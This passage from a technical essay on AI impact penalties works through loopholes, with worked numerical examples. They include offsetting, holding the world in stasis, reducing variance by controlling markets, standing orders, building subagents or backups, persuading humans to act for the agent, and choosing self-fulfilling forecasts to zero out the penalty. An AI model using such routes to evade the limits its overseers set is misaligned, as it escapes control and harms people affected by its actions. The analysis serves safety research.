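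In the cancer example, rewarding the AI for every day without cancer would not stop it from killing people in other ways. The designer would also have to reward the lower death rate and every other benefit of the cure that the AI might cancel out.

### Holding the world in place

A stasis incentive is a reason for an AI to keep the world on its forecast course, including parts unrelated to the task. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI edits its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had never acted on its instructions. In another, it spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the expected state.

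In his weather example, an AI does several tasks in sequence. Any action disturbs the weather, so the AI uses its first task, painting cars, to release machines that quietly build a weather-control system. This doesn't undo the disturbance from the first task, but later tasks will no longer disturb the weather.

Commenters on Armstrong's 2012 proposal worried that even an AI that only answers questions might take extreme steps to make the world match its forecast. In one commenter's example, researchers ask the AI whether a certain program will ever halt. The AI works out that the answer will prove a theorem, which will lead to new physics and then to a new energy technology with large social effects. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would show the researchers how important the question was. Every option changes the world, and the story ends with an explosion. In a milder version,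 the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI does everything it can to reunite them.

The reply was that Armstrong's proposal already defined doing nothing as a blank output, which a random event could also produce. People would react the same way to a deliberate blank as to an accidental one, so staying silent has no impact by definition. Silence is therefore safe but useless, and an AI that gives a real answer still has a reason to cancel the consequences it foresees. The reply also suggested not measuring people's reactions to the answer, which would remove that reason but would also exempt most of the harm an answer could do from the penalty.

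### An incentive to make events more certain

In the conveyor-belt worlds, the forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing was exactly right. Forecasts of a market are at best right on average, and the remaining uncertainty gives the agent another reason to intervene, even if it has no effects of its own to undo.

Let Y be the outcome and f the forecast. The expected squared gap between them is

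E[(Y − f)²] = (E[Y] − f)² + Var(Y).

The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the average outcome. The second is the variance, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around that average. A perfectly honest and well-informed forecaster can bring the first term to 0, but the variance remains. Once there is nothing more to learn, the forecaster can reduce the variance only by making the event itself more certain.

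If a yes-or-no event has probability p and is scored as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, an honest forecaster predicts p, and the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome is p(1 − p). A forecaster who can raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, and honestly predicts 0.95, cuts that gap from 0.25 to 0.0475. Anyone who rewards forecasters for accuracy creates the same incentive to make events more predictable.

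This calculation applies when the penalty compares the outcome with what the agent expected, so that the forecast changes with the agent's plans. If the forecast instead assumes the agent does nothing, it stays fixed, and the expected squared gap is f² + p(1 − 2f), where f is the forecast probability of the event and p is its probability given what the agent does. If f is 0.5, the result is 0.25 whatever the agent does. If f is 0.6, leaving the event alone gives 0.24 and making it certain gives 0.16. The agent therefore lowers its expected penalty by guaranteeing whichever result was already more likely.

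When the forecast is of a price, the agent can gain by removing the uncertainty without changing the average. Suppose that without the agent, the price of grain would rise by either 2% or 6%, with equal probability. The do-nothing forecast is the average, 4%, and the variance is 4. Buying grain still adds 3 percentage points. The table gives the expected penalty under three comparisons. The middle column adds up the differences in probability over all possible prices, as in the storm example, with a maximum of 2. The last column compares the price with what it would have been without the agent, given the same luck.

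| What the agent does | Outcome against do-nothing forecast | One forecast distribution against the other | Outcome against do-nothing outcome, same luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the rise at 4% without buying | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Buys | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Buys and holds the rise at 4% | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the first column, an agent with no order to fill can cut its penalty from 4 to 0 by taking control of the price. The penalty in the middle column has no variance term, because it doesn't depend on how the month turned out. If the agent leaves the market alone, the two distributions are identical and the penalty is 0, however uncertain the price. Making the price more certain changes one of the distributions and adds to the penalty. This measure is crude. It reaches its maximum whenever the two distributions have no price in common, so it cannot rank the last three rows. It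 also permits offsetting, because an agent that buys and then restores the original 50:50 chance of 2% or 6% would score 0.

Comparing only the average of each forecast also leaves out the variance, so an idle agent would neither gain nor lose by holding the rise at 4%.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) formally test for interference by removing the task reward and checking whether any course of action then scores better than the baseline. The first column fails this test because holding the price scores better than doing nothing.

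Their own design rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, except those that would have become impossible anyway. They proved that this design passes the test in worlds without randomness. In the sushi world, the agent interfered in every episode without that exception and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the reward, the exception cut the interference rate from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

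For worlds with randomness, Krakovna and colleagues favour a same-luck comparison. In their example, a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the vase break when the person was going to knock it over, and should avoid breaking it itself in the other 90%. To score this, the designer has to know which case it is, and they say it is unclear how to do that outside a simulator.

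The variance also undermines the cautious practice of starting with a very large μ. If the penalty compares outcomes with the do-nothing forecast, a larger μ gives the agent more reason to take control. With μ at 100, holding the price at 4% and buying nothing adds 400 to U.

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) shows what such control can look like. Its agents received rewards only for reaching situations they found unsurprising, and they learned to play Tetris and Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over.

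*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared several such rewards in a world with an empty room and a busy room full of moving dots, which the agent could freeze. An agent rewarded for predictable observations often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the dots and watched them. Another agent got more reward the less its beliefs about the whole world varied, including its beliefs about parts it could not currently see. It went looking for the dots and froze them. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that around living things, such an agent might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it expected cooperation to leave it less uncertain.

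These agents' only goal was predictability, whereas an agent with an impact penalty has to balance the penalty against a task. The experiments therefore show which behaviour the variance term favours, but not how often an agent would choose that behaviour at the expense of its task.

### The dark-room problem

A similar problem arises for theories of animal behaviour. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms act to minimise surprise, meaning how improbable their sensations are. Critics object that an animal could do this best by finding a dark, unchanging room and staying there.

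Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the animal expects. A dark room minimises H(s), the unpredictability of the sensations s by themselves, but the principle concerns H(s|m), their average surprise given the animal's model of the world, m. An animal that expects a rich and changing environment would find a dark room surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves have models that fit that environment.

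Thornton, an information theorist, objects that the principle is compatible with almost any behaviour if the model can be chosen freely. He imagines surprise-minimising camera robots at a football ground. One robot, whose model is based on the texture of neighbouring pixels, wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. Friston grants that minimising surprise is a truism on its own, but argues that evolution also selects among models. The three do not reach agreement.

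*The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark-room problem as a cluster of concerns, including whether the theory can specify which environment, other than a dark room, an organism will move to occupy. An impact penalty does specify an environment, the world in the do-nothing forecast, so Friston's reply partly applies. If the agent froze the grain price, its penalty would be (0 − 4)² = 16, compared with 4 for leaving the market alone. But holding the rise at exactly 4% would reduce the penalty to zero, so the penalty still favours a market with no surprises.

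### Whether control would be penalised too

Controlling a market, let alone the weather, is a large change to the world, so one might expect an impact penalty to deter it. One participant in the 2012 discussion asked why an AI that needed massive resources to cancel its influence would not turn itself off instead.

The argument works well for penalties that compare two forecast distributions. Doing nothing already has a penalty of 0, so an idle agent cannot gain by taking control. An agent with a task to do can still gain by offsetting, but only if offsetting causes less measured change than it cancels. One advantage of Armstrong and Levinstein's list of millions of variables is that it might register the warehouses, freight and staff that an agent would need to hold down the price of grain.

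It works less well when the penalty compares outcomes with a forecast. Holding the price steady removes a variance of 4, so it lowers the expected penalty whenever its other measured effects add less than 4. Tracking more variables doesn't solve this, because it also gives the agent more variance to remove. With 1,000 prices as uncertain as that of grain, an idle agent would have an expected penalty of 4,000, and any scheme that steadied them all would lower it if the scheme's other measured effects added less than 4,000. Because the gaps are squared, the penalty is also small when control is spread thinly over many variables. Moving one variable by 3 points adds 9, while moving 100 variables by 0.1 points each adds 1 in total.

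Chaotic systems weaken the argument further. If a penalty counts every change in the weather, any action brings it near its maximum, so steering the weather adds little to the penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer must then choose between a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing and a lower one at which the penalty may not distinguish harmful side effects from chaotic changes.

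The baseline also affects whether building a system to control the world lowers the agent's total penalty. Suppose that building a system to steady the price of grain adds 36 to the penalty and then saves 4 a month. With a never-deployed baseline, the system counts as a deviation for as long as it exists, which may add more to the penalty than the system saves. A step-by-step baseline counts the construction only once, because the finished system is then part of what would happen if the agent did nothing, so the savings offset the initial penalty after nine months.

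## Arranging what would happen anyway

A do-nothing forecast describes what would happen if the agent stopped acting, which depends partly on what the agent has already done. An agent can start a process that will produce some result unless someone stops it. An accurate do-nothing forecast made after that point includes the result, so a penalty measured against that forecast doesn't count it.

### The standing order

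Suppose on the 1st of the month, the grain agent instructs a broker to buy the grain on the 30th unless the agent cancels. Before the instruction, the do-nothing forecast was a price rise of 4%. Afterwards it is 7%, because the broker will buy even if the agent does nothing more. The price then rises 7%, matching the new forecast, so the penalty is 0. Without the agent, nobody would have placed the order, so the never-deployed baseline stays at 4% and gives a penalty of 9.

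The standing order avoids the penalty under the step-by-step baseline, which compares each action with a pause. Placing the order on the 1st moves no price that day, so it incurs no penalty. The agent then does nothing from the 2nd to the 30th, and doing nothing always scores 0 under this baseline. Turner and colleagues give that guarantee as one of their reasons for choosing it. Cancelling the order on the 30th, however, would incur a penalty of 9, because it would reduce the price rise from 7% to 4%.

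Placing a standing order is not deception, because it makes the forecast of 7% true. If the developers made the agent sit out a month, the price would still rise 7%. The agent may also have told them about the order. An agent that instead rewrites its model to predict 7% whether or not it acts holds a false belief, and the same test could expose it, because the price would rise only 4%.

Remedies for false beliefs therefore don't help. An agent that judges its plans by its present model will correctly predict that the order raises later forecasts of what would happen if it did nothing, so the plan will score well. Making the learning process uninfluenceable works only if the baseline is a fact the agent cannot alter. That baseline could be the price rise in a world without the agent, but not the price rise if the agent stopped now, because the order affects it.

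The agent doesn't need to intend to evade the penalty either. Companies use standing orders for convenience, and training on u − μR with a step-by-step baseline would reinforce their use because they deliver the same grain at a lower penalty.

### Agents that would do each other's work

Yudkowsky describes a related problem on Arbital and credits Armstrong with noticing it. Two AIs share a task, and if either doesn't act, the other will do all of it. Each calculates that the outcome would be almost the same if it did nothing, so each assigns itself almost no impact, however large their joint effect.

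In the grain market, two purchasing agents might each buy half the order and add 1.5 percentage points to the price rise. If either stopped, the other would buy the whole order, so the price rises 7% whatever either one does alone, and both penalties are 0. The never-deployed baseline also fails, because if the company had never switched on one agent, the other would have bought everything. The baseline price rise is 4% only if the baseline excludes both agents.

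Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. Each purchasing agent would then calculate its penalty as if the other were off. It would expect to buy all the grain itself, compare 7% with 4%, and get a penalty of 9.

However, Armstrong and Levinstein also use this indifference to let AIs do together what neither could do alone. In their example, two AIs aim a laser to deflect an asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each considers only the case in which the other is off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI counts its own output as low impact, but with both coordinates the laser hits the asteroid. Indifference therefore restores the penalty when either agent could do the whole job, but removes it when the job needs both. It also works only if the AIs cannot observe each other, whereas two buyers in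 one market would see each other's orders. They call the idea a patch for one problem and do not claim that it rules out others.

An agent might also build its own backup. Suppose the baseline restarts with each month's task. In the first month, the agent buys the grain and builds a second agent that will buy whenever the first does not. The backup doesn't affect that month's price, so the penalty is still 9. In the second month, the do-nothing forecast includes the backup's purchase, so the penalty is 0 and the total is 9 instead of 18. With a never-deployed baseline, the original agent's penalty would still be 18, because without it there would be no backup. But the backup would get no penalty under that baseline, because the original agent would have bought the grain without it.

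One response is to penalise the agent in the first month for what the backup will do in the second. Yudkowsky objects that the agent would then minimise its impact across tasks, which could give it a reason to influence its programmers to assign it tasks with less impact.

### Subagents

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works through a similar loophole in a small grid world. A robot's task is to get a robot onto a blue button. Its penalty is a version of attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, so the penalty depends on how quickly the robot itself could get there. The robot can build a second robot, the subagent, from nearby parts.

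With a step-by-step baseline, the robot assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to wait two turns and then pursue the task without restriction, and attaches the legs. None of these steps changes how quickly the robot could reach the red button, so none carries a penalty. The robot does nothing from then on, and its penalty stays at 0 whatever the subagent does. In his companion post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong notes that this defeats every deviation measure in a world without randomness, because an idle agent's actual state and its baseline state are the same.

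When the baseline is a world where the AI was never deployed, whether the AI gains by building a subagent depends on what the penalty measures. If the penalty measures features of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein's does with its list of variables, the AI gains nothing, because the subagent's effects on those features count in full.

If the penalty measures the agent's own abilities, building a subagent can help the agent avoid it. A robot that takes the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so it could reach the red button sooner than if it had stayed at the start. It is penalized for this gain in ability, so it takes a long detour. If it builds a subagent and stays put, the subagent can take the short route without penalty, because the penalty measures only how quickly the builder could reach the red button. But the builder has to give up control of the subagent.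 If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the builder could have the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would return.

Adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong notes that the builder could use a rolling boulder instead, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south.

Penalties for losing ability are harder to avoid by building a subagent than penalties for gaining it. If the builder has to give its own legs to the subagent, the builder can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty, unless the subagent would go there on the builder's orders. Relative reachability counts only losses, so subagents undermine it less than attainable utility preservation, which is also meant to limit gains. Naiff and Goel add that gains in power weaken relative reachability indirectly,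 because a powerful agent has more ways to make large changes while keeping its options open.

The table shows which baselines each arrangement defeats when the penalty does not look ahead.

| Arrangement | Step-by-step baseline | Never-deployed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order left by the agent | Defeated | Holds |
| Two agents, built by others, that would do each other's work | Defeated | Defeated |
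| Backup built by the agent | Defeated | Holds for the original agent, defeated for the backup |
| Subagent, penalty on changes to the world | Defeated | Holds |
| Subagent, penalty on the agent's gains in ability | Defeated | Mostly defeated |
| Subagent, penalty on the agent's losses of ability | Defeated | Holds |

Armstrong traces the subagent problem to penalties that depend on what the agent could do later. An agent can lower such a penalty by restricting its own future choices, even without a subagent. For example, if a robot could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could pass the red button without a penalty because it could no longer turn towards the button.

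### Why a fixed baseline is not a simple answer

Fixing the baseline at deployment would give the standing order a penalty of 9, but it would also reward offsetting. The step-by-step baseline removes that reward because it includes whatever the agent has already done. For the same reason, it gives no penalty when the broker fills the order.

Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a set period, and the penalty compares the plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. If the period is three months, the penalty is 9 for a standing order that the broker fills in the second month and zero for one filled in the fourth. The agent can also gain by offsetting within the three months. Naiff and Goel think short-term offsetting may be acceptable, or even useful, as when the agent closes a door it has opened. Reversing old changes is more dangerous, because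 people may have made decisions that rely on them.

### Charging for delayed effects in advance

The usual fix keeps the step-by-step baseline but penalizes an effect when the agent sets it in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact when the agent lets go, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. They therefore run the model forward twice with the agent idle, once after its action and once after it does nothing for that step, and compare these inaction rollouts.

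This penalizes the standing order. On the 1st, the model predicts 7% if the agent places the order and then stops, and 4% if it stops at once. The penalty is 9, the same as for buying the grain directly.

But the penalty counts an effect only if the rollout runs long enough to include it. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested compared outcomes at the ninth time step. If each step were a day, their penalty would miss an order due on the 30th. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future steps, in which an outcome k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. This includes every future effect, but distant effects count for less. If a purchase n days from now permanently raises the price by 3 points, the weighted gap is 3γⁿ.

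The table applies this to an order worth 6 to u, with γ at 0.996 for both the reward and the penalty.

| Days until the broker buys | Discounted value of the order | Penalty (squared gap) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 30 | 5.3 | 7.1 | −1.8 |
| 365 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The agent would refuse to buy this grain today but would arrange to buy it in a year. The total becomes positive once the delay exceeds 101 days, because squaring makes the penalty shrink faster than the reward. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, both would shrink at the same rate, and delay would not turn a negative total positive.

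Rollouts also miss effects that the model does not predict when the agent acts. Suppose the agent signs a supply contract that renews automatically, but its model doesn't include the renewal clause. Signing then incurs no penalty. If the model is updated to include the clause a week later, the do-nothing forecast rises to 7%, but the renewal is already part of the baseline, so the agent is never penalized for it. A never-deployed baseline would give a penalty of 9 as soon as the model was correct. Under rollouts, the agent therefore gets a lower penalty if it reads the contract after signing it rather than before.

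Lindner and colleagues criticise the assumption that the agent will stop after its next action. Under that assumption, a robot that jumps cannot plan its landing. They suggest that the rollout after the agent's action could follow its current policy instead. If the baseline still assumed inaction, this would make standing orders more attractive. For an agent that planned to buy on the 30th, the forecast would be 7% against a baseline of 4% every day from the 1st, for a total penalty of 270. Leaving a standing order on the 1st would incur a penalty of 9 only once.

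### Whether rollouts stop subagents

In the comments on Armstrong's posts, Krakovna argued that the subagent escapes the penalty only because it never achieves the auxiliary goal. The designer could therefore choose goals that any subagent would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before its creation. Armstrong replied that a penalty for building a subagent is not enough if every other useful action is penalized more. Krakovna accepted that delegation could reduce the agent's total penalty in some cases. For example, a step-by-step baseline with rollouts penalizes a driver on a winding road for each turn of the wheel, because doing nothing would cause a crash. A driver that built a subagent to steer would avoid those repeated penalties.

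In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong proposes a subagent that behaves differently in the imagined future used to calculate the penalty. In that future, the builder waits and then pursues the auxiliary goal, which gives a measure of its abilities. The subagent would keep the builder's ability at its baseline level in that case, but would be almost unrestricted once a harmless signal showed that the builder was doing something else. Krakovna doubted that a subagent could meet this condition for every goal and every rollout length unless it did nothing at all. Armstrong worked out his grid-world examples by hand for a single auxiliary goal. They show that the loophole exists, but not that a learning agent could find it with the 30 random goals that Turner and colleagues used by default.

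The trick would not help the grain agent, whose penalty depends on prices. If a signal from the agent released a hidden order, sending the signal would raise the forecast from 4% to 7% and incur a penalty of 9.

### Defaults that other people set up

Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a subagent. The grain agent might convince a manager that head office should order grain automatically every month. If the agent's model predicts the result, the penalty computed with a rollout is 9 for a single persuasive memo. But if the agent sends 30 memos, each of which raises the forecast by 0.1 points, the squared gaps add up to only 0.3. Acting through others is also a problem for the risk charge in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026). The charge uses a safe default fixed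 in advance by contract, but it does not automatically cover actions routed through proxy agents.

The penalty disappears if the designer exempts the agent's messages. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the easiest way to get useful work from a low-impact AI. They compare a world where the AI sends a message with one where the AI is off and a random process produces the same message. The manager would follow the memo in both worlds, so the price would rise 7% in both and the penalty would be 0, even with a never-deployed baseline. They warn that the exemption does not make the message itself safe.

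## Forecasts that change what they describe

A memo can move the price of grain because a manager reads it and places an order. The agent's do-nothing forecast can also move the price if, for example, a food company publishes it for investors or feeds it to software that schedules purchases. Traders who expect a rise buy early, which adds to the rise. Such a forecast is called a performative prediction, meaning one that affects the outcome it predicts.

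Performative predictions can make themselves true or false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

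### Whether a public forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible. Any widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty trying to predict each other's actions, which leaves each endlessly guessing at the other's guesses (Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*).

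Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They separated private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction would still come true. They studied prices, and Herbert Simon reached the same answer for election forecasts that year.

The answer depends on the response function R, where R(f) is the outcome that follows when the forecaster announces f. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the outcome it brings about, or R(f) = f. At least one self-consistent forecast exists if forecasts and outcomes both lie between a lowest value L and a highest value H, and R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

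To prove it, let g(f) = R(f) − f, the outcome minus the forecast. The outcome is at least L when the forecast is L, so g(L) ≥ 0, and at most H when the forecast is H, so g(H) ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, it equals zero somewhere from L to H, and there R(f) = f.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome runs up the side. A pencil line from the left edge to the right edge has to touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, unless the pencil leaves the square or lifts off the paper.

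The theorem needs both bounds and continuity. Without bounds, traders could drive the price one point above any forecast, so no forecast would come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example without continuity. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 if it is above ½. A forecaster who keeps announcing the previous outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The best forecast is ½, which misses by ½ whether the outcome is 0 or 1.

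Forecasters can get around such jumps by randomising. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure is right on average, because the two errors cancel. Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can find randomised forecasts that are accurate on average in this way, however abruptly people respond, as long as the outcomes are bounded.

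Finding a self-consistent forecast can still be hard. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how much people believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

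### Choosing the forecast to fit the purchase

In the grain market, suppose that the price rise in percentage points is

y = 2 + 0.5f + a,

where f is the published do-nothing forecast and a is the agent's push, the amount its buying adds directly. If the agent stays out of the market, the only self-consistent forecast is 4, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If it publishes 4 and then buys, with a push of 3, the price rises 7% and the penalty is 9, as before.

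Now let the agent choose the forecast as well. The penalty becomes

(y − f)² = (2 + a − 0.5f)².

With a push of 3, the penalty is zero when f is 10, so the agent announces 10. That announcement adds 5 points to the price, whereas announcing 4 would have added only 2. The price then rises 10%, matching the forecast, even though it would have risen 6 points less if the agent had announced 4 and not pushed.

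The agent can avoid the penalty for any push a by announcing 4 + 2a. A push of 20 would raise the price by 44% and still carry no penalty. Raising μ doesn't help, because μ multiplies zero, so the penalty doesn't constrain the agent. The same is true if the response is a curve rather than a straight line, because adding a fixed push to a continuous response function gives another continuous function. As long as the outcomes stay within the same bounds, Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem guarantees a zero-penalty forecast for every push.

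If the agent announces a do-nothing forecast of 10%, the forecast is false, because the price would rise only 7% if the agent then didn't buy. But the agent does buy, so its forecasts match market prices perfectly. Perdomo similarly observes that when forecasts shape their own outcomes, the data look as though the forecaster is very accurate and has no influence. Keeping the agent from buying for a month after the announcement would expose the error.

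Two practical limits on this strategy are weak. First, a buyer usually wants low prices. If each extra point on the price lowers u by 1, the agent does best by announcing 9. The price then rises 9.5% and the penalty is 0.25. Second, the agent may not know exactly how traders respond. If it believes each point of forecast adds 0.5 points to the price, but the true figure is 0.4, announcing 10 leads to a rise of 9% and a penalty of 1.

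A jump in the response doesn't restore the penalty either. Suppose the government releases grain from its reserves whenever the published forecast is above 8%, which takes 4 points off the price rise. With a push of 3, no forecast is self-consistent, but the agent can still announce 8. The price then rises 9%, and the penalty is 1 instead of 9. The worst case for the agent is a push of 4, where its lowest possible penalty is 4, compared with 16 if it announces 4.

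A penalty that compares two honest forecasts, both made after the announcement, is harder to avoid. Once the agent has announced 10, its world model predicts a rise of 10% if it buys and 7% if it doesn't, so the penalty is 9, as it would be after any other announcement. But this penalty leaves out the 3 points that the higher announcement added to the price. To include them, the designer has to treat the announcement as one of the agent's actions and compare the 10% rise with the rise in a month when the agent published 4 and bought nothing. The penalty is then 36.

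### Learning and steering

Perdomo, Zrnic and their co-authors extended the idea of a response function to machine learning. Engineers normally train a predictor to minimise its average error on data from a fixed source. In the performative version, the data depend on which predictor is in use. If θ stands for the predictor's settings, the distribution map D gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that results from using it. The performative risk is the predictor's expected error on those data:

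PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is a data point and ℓ is the error measure. In the grain market, θ is the single number f, and D(f) is the price rise that follows when the agent announces f. If the push is fixed and the error is squared, the performative risk is the impact penalty.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the basic framework, the world responds to each predictor as if it were the first one deployed. Real traders remember past forecasts and might stop trusting a bad forecaster. But an agent that announces 10 and then buys would not lose their trust this way, because its forecasts keep coming true.

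Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the predictor already in use and θ its replacement, and let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the error of the new predictor on data produced under the old one. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new predictor's error on the world as it is under the old predictor, and reducing it is learning. The bracketed part is the change in error caused by the new predictor's effect on the world, and making it negative is steering.

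The table applies this to a push of 3 when the forecast already in use is 4. Under that forecast the price rises 7%, so the first term is the squared distance from 7.

| New forecast | Error under current conditions | Change due to the forecast's own effect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | +2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 9 | −9 | 0 |

A forecaster that only learns would announce 7, which fits current conditions perfectly. Traders would respond, the price would rise 8.5%, and the penalty would be 2.25. Announcing 10 lowers the penalty from 9 to 0, but 10 is as far from 7 as the old forecast was. The agent has therefore learned nothing by the first measure, and the whole fall in the penalty comes from steering.

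Steering accounts for less of the gain when traders respond more weakly to the forecast. If each point of forecast added only 0.2 points to the price, and the honest do-nothing forecast were still 4, the zero-penalty forecast would be 7.75. Steering would then provide about 0.6 points of the 9-point gain, and the formula would count the rest as learning. But the agent would have "learned" the effect of its own purchase, which a do-nothing forecast is supposed to leave out.

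In this market, the forecast with no error is also self-consistent. When chance affects the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected error may not be self-consistent, as Perdomo and his co-authors show with a biased coin. In a version of their example, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each additional point of forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.3 points. The self-consistent forecast is about 64.3%, with an expected squared error of 0.230. If the forecaster announces 75%, heads comes up 67.5% of the time. That forecast is 7.5 points too high, but its expected squared error is only 0.225 because the outcome has become more certain. The 75% forecast is performatively optimal, meaning it has the lowest expected error when its own effect on the outcome is included.

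In Perdomo's example with the one-point jump, the difference is much larger. Randomising around 50% gives forecasts that are right on average, but their expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in that example. Announcing 0% or 100% gives an error of 0.01, because the event then almost never or almost always happens.

These forecasts reduce variance, as the agent did earlier by holding the grain price steady, but now the agent doesn't have to buy anything or control the market. The alignment post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same danger for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, when developers judge them by accuracy. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that people may be overconfident for a similar reason: when confidence improves the chance of success, the most rewarding level of confidence is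 higher than the accurate one.

### When several forecasts are honest

A designer could require the do-nothing forecast to be true: if the agent announces f and stays out of the market, the price rises by f. In the straight-line example, only a forecast of 4 meets this requirement, and the penalty for buying returns to 9. But the requirement determines the forecast only if exactly one forecast is self-consistent.

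If people respond strongly enough to forecasts, more than one forecast can be self-consistent, meaning that it would come true once people had responded to it. From the lower of two self-consistent forecasts to the higher, the outcome rises by exactly as much as the forecast, so somewhere between them it must rise at least one for one with the forecast. If the response is always weaker than that, or in the opposite direction, at most one forecast can be self-consistent.

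Palacio-Vera uses a model with two types of people to show which social situations produce strong responses. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Customers in a bank run are trackers, because each withdraws money for fear that the others will. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even if a correct private one is not.

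Suppose that grain traders behave like trackers. They ignore forecasts of up to 5%, in which case the price rises 4% without the agent. Between 5% and 8%, each extra point of forecast adds 2 points to the price rise. Above 8%, the price rises 10% regardless of the forecast. The agent's buying still adds 3 points. This market has three self-consistent do-nothing forecasts.

| Published forecast | Price rise if the agent stays out | Price rise if the agent buys | Penalty for buying |
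|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 9 |

All three forecasts are honest, because each matches what the agent would believe after making it. Treutlein and Hudson call such a prediction a fixed point in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. If the agent did nothing for a month, whichever forecast it had published would come true.

Since the penalty is the same in every row, the agent can pick the forecast that suits its task. If it has to buy grain cheaply, it will publish a forecast of 4%. If the company already has full warehouses and rewards the agent for the value of the stock, the agent will publish 10%. The price then rises 10% when it could have risen 4%, without the agent having to buy any grain, and the penalty is 0.

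A more accurate world model would not help, because the agent isn't wrong about anything. As long as publishing a forecast doesn't count as an action, the question of what would happen if the agent did nothing has three correct answers.

Such large differences may be uncommon. The post *Predicting perverse donors* argues that a self-confirming prediction is usually close to what would have happened without it, though in theory the two need not be connected. Donors, for example, cannot give more money than they have, and most have roughly decided how much to give. The exceptions tend to be situations that could easily have gone either way, notably in politics. The invented grain market has a tipping point of this kind between 5% and 8%. Even if tipping points are rare, a penalty that tracks millions of variables could include many of them, and an agent that publishes all its forecasts could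 choose the outcome at each one.

### When the forecast has no influence

If nobody acts on an agent's forecasts, the agent cannot use them to steer outcomes. The distribution map is then constant, the bracketed term in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula is zero for every forecast, and the agent can reduce its error only by learning.

A forecast's readers also have no influence over some outcomes. Publishing a forecast of tomorrow's air pressure won't change the pressure, but a trusted forecast of share prices could move them within minutes.

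A forecast can be read and acted on even if it is never published. If the company's budgeting software uses the forecast to decide when to order grain, the forecast affects the price even though no outside trader has seen it. Traders may also be able to infer the forecast from the agent's orders.

The next table compares different responses to a published forecast. The agent's push is 3 throughout, and the constant in the price formula is adjusted so that the honest do-nothing forecast is always 4.

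| Effect on the price of each extra point of forecast | Zero-penalty forecast | Movement from the honest 4% |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 points | 10 | 6 |
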